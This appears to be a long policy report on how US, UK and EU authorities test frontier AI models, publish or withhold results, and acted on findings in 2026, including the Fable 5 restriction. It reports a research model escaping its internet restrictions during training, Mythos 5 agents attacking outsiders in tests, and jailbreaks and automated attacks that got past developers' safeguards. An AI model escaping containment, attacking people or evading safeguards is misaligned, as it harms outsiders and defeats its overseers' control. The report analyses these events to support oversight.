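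Danger can arise even earlier, during training. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model escaped the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and someone acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. A month before the escape, OpenAI had announced that staff would immediately pause a run if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

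OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools, until 1 October. A test shortly before release could not have prevented the escape, because the model was still in training. The company now seems to accept that checks have to come sooner. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It treats a full safety case as something to work towards.

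On the same day, OpenAI delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI was weighing that against unauthorised behaviour. This is what people hope a check before release will achieve. But holding a model back protects the public only from what customers would do with it, not from what it might do inside the company.

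Companies may soon hold back more of their models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources told her about debates over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, or whether to train new ones at all. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back.

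Mills's sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their view that the models are difficult or impossible to control. But public evidence supports the claim that the unreleased models are stronger, at least in mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

If the strongest models never reach customers, testing triggered by release will never cover them. Testers would keep reporting accurately on the second-best models, which a government could mistake for the frontier. In Bova and colleagues' terms, the estimate would stay too low, however sensitive the tests were, because nobody was testing the most dangerous systems.

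UK AISI has begun testing safeguards that companies use internally, and in July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier companies use on their own AI agents. This work can reveal whether a company would notice an unreleased model misbehaving, but, like access to models, it depends on the company's agreement. To close this gap by law, a government would have to tie its tests to training or internal use instead of release, for example by requiring notice when a company first gives a model to its staff.

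### Open-weight models and the test of Kimi K3

A late test of an open-weight model may be of no use in deciding whether to release it. CAISI assessed Kimi K2 Thinking after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the model in November 2025. In the assessment, which NIST published, CAISI found that the model was the most capable from a Chinese developer at the time but still behind the leading American models. The findings were useful intelligence, but they came too late to affect the release.

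The testers were quicker with the next major version, Kimi K3. Moonshot began offering the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters, or weights, by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before that date. It reports these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 for the best American models, 11 for GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader |
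| The Last Ones completed | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 for the most capable closed models |
| Score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in web browser software | 32% | 24% for GLM-5.2 |
| Flaws exploited well enough to run any code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average for the best models |

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The model was clearly behind the frontier, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. They called their assessment preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

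One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from well under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, a user would need 22 independent attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. A company that hosts a closed model might notice the failed attempts and ban the user, but nobody can do that to a person running a downloaded copy.

The test came before Moonshot released the weights, a step that cannot be reversed, but it left only four days to act on the result. Neither institute had the power to stop a Chinese company. A worse result might have led the two governments to warn network operators or approach Moonshot privately, but they would have had almost no time to do so. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

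### How much warning closed models give

Governments may not need to test each open-weight model before its release if they have already tested a closed model with similar abilities. Open models trail closed ones, so testing today's best closed model also helps forecast the abilities of models that anyone will soon be able to download. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

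AISI measured this by matching each open model with earlier closed models that had similar scores. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on short tasks that test particular skills. In longer simulated attacks, it did only as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI puts more weight on the short tasks because it has many more of them. It made no special effort to draw out the open models' full abilities, so the real delay may be slightly shorter.

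At the time, AISI would not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. Kimi K3's results partly answer that question. It averaged 17 steps in The Last Ones, close to Opus 4.6's 16, which suggests a delay of five months. It also completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, matching GPT-5.5's first result from only three months before. But it could not use any of the 41 browser flaws to run code, which left it far behind the best closed models in developing exploits. How much warning a government gets evidently depends on which ability it is worried about.

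AISI describes the four to seven months as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Defenders should also expect attackers' costs to fall. At the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

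The warning period is much too short for a government to draft a law from scratch, but a regulator that already had the power to act could do so in time. A six-month study of the closed model would use up most or all of the warning period.

Slow detection shortens the warning further. Suppose that task length keeps doubling every 4.7 months and that each doubling counts as one level on the danger scale of Bova and colleagues. The second assumption is a guess. Their stronger tests detected a crossed threshold half a level late, or about 2.4 months, which would leave 1.6 to 4.6 months before an open model crossed the same threshold. Their weaker tests were 1.5 levels late, or about seven months, so the dangerous ability could be freely available by the time testers noticed it in a closed model.

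GPT-6.2 Astra has succeeded in Zero Energy. If open models continue to lag by the same amount, anyone may be able to download a model with similar hacking ability in the first half of 2027. Governments have this warning only because OpenAI released the model and let UK AISI test it. If companies start keeping their strongest models to themselves, testers might first encounter a dangerous new ability in an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw once it is released.

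## Who sees the results

A test result can change a government's decision only if someone who can act on it receives enough detail to judge it. The developer usually sees the result first, and security agencies, ministers, legislators and the public may see it later. They need different information. An engineer repairing a safeguard needs the exact prompts that defeated it. A minister needs to know how worried to be and how sure the testers are. Legislators need evidence they can quote in a debate, and outside researchers need enough of the method to find the testers' mistakes.

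### The joint reports of 2024

The American and British institutes once informed most of these readers through one report per model. In late 2024 they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published a long technical report on each. Each developer received the initial findings before its model came out.

In the Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and the margins of error. To test the safeguards, UK AISI reused, unchanged, a jailbreak it had written for the previous version of the model. The new model complied with 77.8% of harmful requests from a public collection on a single attempt, and with 97.8% at least once in five attempts. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. The report identified the attack only as "Known Attack #1", so readers could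 learn how weak the safeguards were without learning how to bypass them. UK AISI withheld its biology findings entirely.

The o1 report gave readers enough detail to question its rankings. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges at least once in ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. That is a difference of only four challenges (18 against 14), which is not much to base a ranking on. The institutes also disclosed that their version of o1 lacked some of the final safeguards and had trouble using tools, so a better-adapted version might score higher. Experts from the NSA and CISA, the American cyber defence agency, read records of the runs and commented on how realistic the challenges were.

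Neither report made a recommendation, and the institutes warned readers not to treat the findings as a sign that either model was safe or suitable for release. But the public could learn much more from the reports than from OpenAI, whose own safety document for o1 mentioned the government tests but left out the results.

### What the American government stopped publishing

CAISI kept testing and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. According to NIST, evaluators from across government regularly gave CAISI feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. So the results probably reached more officials than before, while the public saw less and less of them.

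- **May.** The Commerce Department took down its announcement of testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI within a week of posting it. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* carries a Reuters report, which found no clear reason for the removal.
- **June.** Administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the new executive order into effect. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.
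- **August.** The White House finished its voluntary testing framework but did not plan to release it. Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).
- **September.** The framework was still unpublished on the 10th, CBS News reported. That month the administration reached an agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. It later declined to produce key documents about the framework anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

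The halt had at least one exception, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 that UK AISI and CAISI published in July. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, as were the DeepSeek and Kimi models in several of CAISI's earlier public evaluations. These reports help businesses choose between suppliers, but the public learns nothing from them about the unreleased American models that CAISI has also tested.

Even the reports on Chinese models may have become narrower. In a letter released in August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), although the administration's own AI Action Plan had instructed it to study these and publish "as appropriate".

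### Security reasons for secrecy

The June order to CAISI came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A public report could help such people by showing which model is best at a particular attack or which safeguard has a flaw that the developer hasn't fixed. Secrecy can also protect the test. Developers who knew the questions could train their models to do well on them, and specialists could not use secret knowledge of real attacks in a public test.

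These are good reasons to hide the questions and the attack methods, but much weaker reasons to hide the rules. The executive order classifies the cyber benchmark and its threshold, but not the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework is supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and which partners get models early. A White House official said being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The administration may be within its rights to withhold the framework, but the official's statement does not explain what harm publishing it would do.

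*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Other critics have had to work from leaks. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* suggests that the framework misses many of the main concerns about AI safety, but outsiders cannot check whether this is fair. The secrecy makes it as hard for the administration's supporters to defend the framework as for critics to find its faults.

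The government has a stronger case for withholding parts of test results. It could probably still publish a good deal, since the 2024 reports gave success rates without describing the attacks. CAISI could also give a company a fixed period to repair a flaw before describing it publicly, as security researchers commonly do.

Some in the president's own party want more openness. In a letter to two White House officials, Republican senator Budd (2026) accepted that the NSA should help address the security risks of leading models, but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe products. His request is compatible with keeping a benchmark classified, and the security reasons for secrecy do not seem to justify refusing it.

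### Who checks the NSA

Mingyan Liu objects that one official, the NSA's director, both sets the standard and applies it, but the director does not act alone. The executive order gives the Treasury and CISA a share in setting the standard, and the director consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others when deciding which models meet it, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Still, the director makes the final decision, and all of these officials work for the same president, so they might well catch a technical error but have much less reason to announce it.

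Liu writes for the Federation of American Scientists that assessment by federally funded research centres would keep the benchmark secret. Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision, much as they do when the government approves cloud services for its own use. This would take extra time and money, but Liu thinks that is manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners. Neither change would require revealing test questions, so the need for secrecy is a weak objection to them.

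### A small centre close to the White House

CAISI could also act as a check on the NSA, but it is small. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The article estimates that UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

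In June 2026 a House committee worked on a bill that would raise the centre's funding to $20 million and write its duties into law. A broader draft bill would authorise $100 million. Legal duties might matter more than the extra money, because the administration can currently change what the centre does without asking Congress.

The centre has also lacked steady leadership. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House ousted both men, but a Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting director. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant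 in November.

By then, officials at the centre had been reporting informally to a White House office, or had at least been asked to, two former officials told the Associated Press. Reuters, citing The Information, had said in October that three senior officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the change to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to the people making decisions about AI.

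Cairncross now has several roles in the same process. He was one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal report. The NSA's director consults him about which models the order covers, and his office refused to produce the framework documents. If the centre's staff thought the NSA had set its threshold too high, they would take that criticism to someone who had helped apply it.

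Some critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that placing the centre closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both effects are plausible, because advisers close to a president can get his attention more easily but may be less willing to embarrass him. Publishing the findings would help outsiders tell the two effects apart, because they could compare the findings with what officials said about them.

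Even CAISI's usefulness is hard to judge when its results are not published. Transformer observes that the developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI's testers may have found less, or they may have told the developers privately and asked for no credit.

Khanna's letter asked the commerce secretary to justify, by 1 September, the changes of director, the deleted documents and the blocked reports. Legislators can ask why they are not seeing results, but a letter does not oblige anyone to hand them over. Classified briefings could inform some members of Congress, but those members could not use the details to persuade colleagues or voters that a law was needed.

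### What Britain publishes

UK AISI is part of a ministry, so it is not independent of government either. According to Transformer, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became its interim director. These links make it easier for the institute's findings to reach ministers and security agencies. Because UK AISI is also close to political leaders, such closeness cannot by itself explain why the American centre went quiet.

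The British institute publishes much more, but it chooses what to publish. Early in 2026, Raconteur counted detailed evaluations of only two named models, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, alongside tests of 22 models that the institute did not name. Anonymous results can show that a problem is common, such as the vulnerability to jailbreaks found in every one of those models. But they are little help to a minister deciding whether a particular company takes adequate precautions.

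Since then UK AISI has published findings about named models, including unflattering ones about Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Some of its results still come out late. Its July comparison of open and closed models, for example, drew on internal tests from 2025. The institute also withholds sensitive methods, which seems right when an attack might work on a model that people are still using.

Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published result is correct. In the earlier example, the better test flagged 170 of 1,000 models and cleared 830. Suppose an institute publishes 90% of its clean results but only half of its flags, because flags are more sensitive. Readers then see 832 results, of which 10% are flags, although the true share is 17%. Of the 168 models with unpublished results, 42 are dangerous, or 25%. So a legislator who knows that the institute tested a model and published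 nothing should be considerably more worried than the 10% starting estimate would justify.

British MPs cannot reason this way because Narayan will not give a full account of which models the institute has tested. A dated list of those models would solve much of the problem without revealing any attack. If an entry would reveal an unreleased product, the institute could leave it out until the product's release.

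### What disclosure laws add

Several American states have started to require information from the developers themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for managing serious risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also requires them to publish a framework, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

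Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the first state law to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits. The law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws can help show whether developers take the precautions they have promised, which model tests mostly do not show. Developers state their promises in a published framework, an auditor can compare those promises with the company's records, and an employee can report a breach that the auditor missed.

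The laws also cover developers that have never signed a testing agreement. If those companies had a run of serious incidents, a government would have a warning that the models its institute had tested were safer than the rest. A developer below New York's revenue threshold could still build something dangerous without appearing in these records.

Incident reports also have the advantage of describing what happened in real use, including failures that no tester had thought to look for. How much they reveal depends on what each law counts as critical. Reporting deadlines also don't help with an incident that nobody has noticed. Anthropic, for example, took about seven months to find the fourth of its break-ins.

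None of this replaces capability tests. A company can follow its framework and still release a dangerous model if the framework requires too little. An audit that only checks whether the company kept its own promises would find no problems, much as a weak test would.

For a government that is still waiting, the state laws may be most useful as trials of regulation. Britain's 2024 conditions included confidence that mandatory measures would reduce risk without unduly burdening companies, which testing a model cannot provide. The first Illinois audits could show what voluntary arrangements missed and how much auditing costs. It will be difficult to compare states, since the same few companies have to comply with all three laws. Comparing the companies' conduct before and after the audits begin should be easier, but governments would have to wait until at least 2028 for that evidence.

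## What governments have done with the findings

A finding may change nothing even when it reaches an official with the power to act on it. In 2026, government testers found serious weaknesses in frontier models and their safeguards. Developers repaired many of these weaknesses, but governments made less use of the findings. The first time the American government forced a released American model off the market, it acted after a warning from a company, not from a government tester.

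### The restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released a new model in two forms on 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had classifiers to block help with hacking and biology. Mythos 5 lacked those safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations, mainly to help them find and fix software flaws.

UK AISI had tested both forms before the release. It judged that Mythos 5, like the earlier Mythos Preview, could attack small company networks with weak security once it had a way in. Its staff also tried to break the launch version of Fable's cyber safeguards, and within a few hours they could get answers to single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a complete one. The results were interim, and the institute was still testing when Anthropic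 released the model. The findings appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), so any American official could have read them on the day of release.

Two other tests made Fable's safeguards look stronger than UK AISI found them to be. None of the 2,000 submissions to a private competition broke the safeguards, though entrants could not automate their attacks. Another tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and none worked.

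It is much less clear what American testers knew. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government helped to test the safeguards by attacking them in the weeks before launch. But the system card's chapter on hacking names no American agency, and the public cannot tell whether CAISI tested the safeguards before release or what it found. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government about the planned release several times and that officials had not objected.

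After the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, also got past Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the news reached the government almost by accident. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that other developers' models worried him too.

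On 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Early that evening the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a directive under export-control law that required government approval before any foreign national could use either model. This covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after Fable went on the market.

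Amazon's report prompted the action, but officials already had other reasons for it. The National Security Agency had reportedly been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had also widened the list of organisations with access to Mythos, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of links to China. Relations between Anthropic and the government were poor even before that because of a dispute over the Pentagon's use of the company's models.

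UK AISI's finding had been public for three days by then and had produced no comparable reaction. Amazon's finding may have been more serious, but outsiders cannot compare the two without the details of both methods. Still, a conversation between Jassy and Bessent probably had more influence than a single page in a document of over 300.

### The dispute over the evidence

Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the process. When it complied, the government had given it only a spoken account of the bypass, and Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. The demonstration Anthropic had reviewed revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make perfect safeguards, and argued that recalling models over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that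 the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in a longer review, several weaker models could find the same flaws that Fable had found, according to Amazon's report. Fable had also written code to exploit one flaw, and all the other models Anthropic tried, at least eight, could do the same. If these results are right, Fable's marginal risk in this case was close to zero, and withdrawing it took little away from attackers. However, the comparison comes from Anthropic, which wanted to redeploy Fable.

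A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the export controls on its latest AI models, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The government says Anthropic dismissed the first warnings, although officials had told it that this release would be the first test case for the June executive order. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. Fox Business also reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the underlying model's full hacking abilities, which contradicts Anthropic's description of the bypass as minor.

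The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* makes a better argument for the restriction than officials made in public. Anthropic had itself decided that the model was too dangerous to release widely without safeguards. If people could easily bypass the safeguards, Fable posed the danger Anthropic had been trying to avoid. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on how much of the model's ability people can access by bypassing the safeguards, which the two sides disputed.

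In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the directive was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that none was required.

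Lutnick's letter came only about a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent. CAISI could have checked Amazon's report in that time, or Kessler may have meant earlier tests of the model's general abilities. Without a published evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether government testing informed the decision or only justified it afterwards.

### How the restriction ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", citing "significant progress" on the risks (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). So the version with fewer safeguards returned first, while the better-protected Fable remained unavailable. This makes sense if officials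 cared most about who was using the model, since they could vet a list of partners but not the public.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which the company said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

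CAISI's verdict presumably reassured the department, but it cannot explain the change of policy by itself. If both sets of safeguards were extraordinarily strong, the tests gave no reason to allow Fable only with the new set. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick gave other grounds in a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions.

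Anthropic also promised government testers more early access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power. A restriction based on limited public evidence may therefore have helped the American government get better evidence about later models.

The episode also showed that the government could take a model off the market, which CAISI cannot do. A test result can now change an American release decision, but nobody has said which results would. The power is open to challenge. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed the underlying powers for models that the public uses over the internet. In an August letter, the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) raised "serious concerns about process, transparency, and strategic effect".

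Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both asked for a fixed review process to replace case-by-case decisions. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler described the restrictions as a step towards objective standards for the whole government. But he told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

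### Findings that developers acted on

Developers have used government findings far more routinely. In 2025 CAISI and UK AISI attacked several versions of the classifiers that protect Anthropic's models, before and after the company deployed them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes unusually deep access. The testers had models with and without protection, internal records of known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores, which showed how close each attack came to succeeding. At critical times the testers and Anthropic were in touch daily.

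The testers found ways to disguise harmful requests, developed several universal jailbreaks, and built a system that improved their attacks automatically. One of the jailbreaks exposed such a basic weakness that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just patching that vulnerability.

This work almost certainly made the models harder to misuse, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much harder, because the company published no success rates from before and after the repairs. A regulator could learn from its account that outside testers found serious holes in the safeguards and that the company acted on them. The repairs are a reason to think that voluntary cooperation works, but the account gives too little detail to weigh them against the holes, which are a reason not to rely on developers alone.

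Staff at the two institutes know more and can brief ministers privately. But repairs can make a law look unnecessary. In the earlier worked example, 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the better test flags 80 of them along with 90 harmless ones. If developers investigate all 170 flagged models and repair every dangerous one they find, and each investigation adds 1 unit of loss, the average loss is 2.17 units per model. That is lower than the 2.85 units when the regulator restricts the flagged models.

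Only 20 of the 1,000 released models, or 2%, would still be dangerous. An official who looked at those models would see a rate below the 5% at which restriction becomes worthwhile, and might conclude that no law was needed. That would be true only while developers kept submitting and repairing their models. If they stopped, the rate would return to 10%.

In written testimony to Congress, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, said that under the voluntary agreements the company kept "full autonomy over when and whether to release AI systems". The company used that autonomy a year later, when it launched Fable while UK AISI was still extending its attack.

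The arrangement can also fail when a government most needs it. After the July incident in which agents built on Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during UK AISI's tests, Anthropic ran simulations of its next model, Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict behaviour in real use. It had declined to give Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before release, so the institute that discovered the problem could not check the improvement in time to influence the launch.

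### Why Britain still has no law

Narayan, Britain's AI minister, defended voluntary testing to MPs on 8 July 2026, more than two weeks before UK AISI's incident, so his testimony was not a response to it. eWeek reported that, as of 6 August, Britain had announced no plan for mandatory testing.

Ministers had more reason to doubt the voluntary system in September. Anthropic's refusal to share Mythos 5.1 caused concern in Whitehall, and soon afterwards the White House asked that American agencies test first. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in the same month.

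On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, instead called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a speech published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that these international principles should come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

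Britain still has no law, although the evidence seems strong enough to meet some of the conditions that ministers set in 2024. UK AISI had repeatedly broken developers' safeguards. Another condition required only doubt about voluntary measures, and a developer that refuses to share two models within a month gives grounds for doubt. There was little evidence on whether a law would work at an acceptable cost, but more tests of models would not have provided it.

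It may also be that no evidence could have been enough, because nobody had said what would be. Even if agents had attacked outsiders in 100 of UK AISI's 122 runs in July, instead of taking unsanctioned actions in 10, the result would not have crossed a threshold, because the 2024 conditions set none. The conditions also would not have obliged a minister to legislate, restrict a model or explain why not. Ministers might well have acted anyway, but they would have been deciding for the first time what the evidence had to show.

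This seems closer to the truth, though Burnham's speech suggests a further reason. A government that wants international agreement first is waiting for other governments, and a test result may do little to hurry them. There is a fair case for seeking agreement first, because the leading developers are mostly American and a British law could not have obtained a model that the White House wanted held back. The case is weaker for incident disclosure and independent checks, which Britain could require on its own from developers that sell their models there.

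### The planned European investigations

After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their models in July, American lawmakers sent Anthropic a letter, from Representative Casar's office, calling for hearings, a full investigation and federal guardrails. European officials had much the same public evidence but more power to follow it up.

By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). On 4 December Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

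A formal investigation is a step between doing nothing and taking a model off the market. It lets officials collect evidence from a developer, under threat of fines, before they decide whether to go further. British ministers, by contrast, have to rely on Anthropic's cooperation to learn how it contains its models.

The Commission's example also has weaknesses. The companies disclosed these incidents themselves, so government testing did not bring them to light. More than four months later, the formal stage had apparently not begun. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research puts such testing outside the Commission's authority.

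The faster response seems to have been the less fair one. The American government restricted Fable within about a day of Jassy's warning, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order. The Commission has taken months, but it must give reasons when it demands access to a model, so a company can at least answer them.

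### Thresholds fixed in advance

A government can decide what evidence would be enough before the evidence arrives. A threshold fixed in advance ties a stated result to a stated action, and it names who must act and by when. A made-up scale for testing a model's cyber safeguards before release might look like this:

| Result after up to five days of expert attack | Action |
|---|---|
| Testers get nothing useful | Release goes ahead |
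| Testers get answers to single questions | Release goes ahead, but the developer has 30 days to repair the safeguards |
| Testers get the model through several steps of an attack | A minister publishes reasons before allowing release |
| Testers get a complete attack | Release waits until a repair passes the same test |

UK AISI's result for Fable would have reached the third row in less than three days. A minister with power over the release would have had to explain why the risk was acceptable, perhaps by using Anthropic's later argument that weaker models could do much the same. Anthropic would have known in advance the standard it had to meet, and the government would have considered the problem before Amazon's report arrived.

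Such a scale would also let people check a government's claim that it is waiting for evidence. If ministers have named the result they are waiting for, anyone can see whether it has been found, but otherwise ministers can always ask for more evidence.

Developers have begun to write scales of their own. After Fable's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which it had been developing with partner companies. The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings of no practical importance, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Assessors score how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. They may use their judgement to raise the resulting level but not to lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is CJS-0, whatever its other features.

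Amazon's bypass would probably have scored CJS-0 on Anthropic's account, because other models could do the same work. On the account in Fox Business, it would have scored near the top of the scale. The scale could not have established who was right, but it would have reduced much of the dispute to a question that CAISI could probably have tested within days. It is still not a complete threshold, because it guides the developer's response but does not commit any government to act.

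When a model's true success rate is close to a rule's threshold, chance can determine whether the rule applies. Suppose a rule is meant to cover models that succeed at an attack at least 20% of the time, and it applies to any model that succeeds in two or more of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 15% would trigger the rule about 46% of the time, and one with a rate of 25% would avoid it about 24% of the time. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 20 successes, each error would occur about 10% of the time. Governments can run that many attempts in most hacking tests, but not in a laboratory trial with human volunteers.

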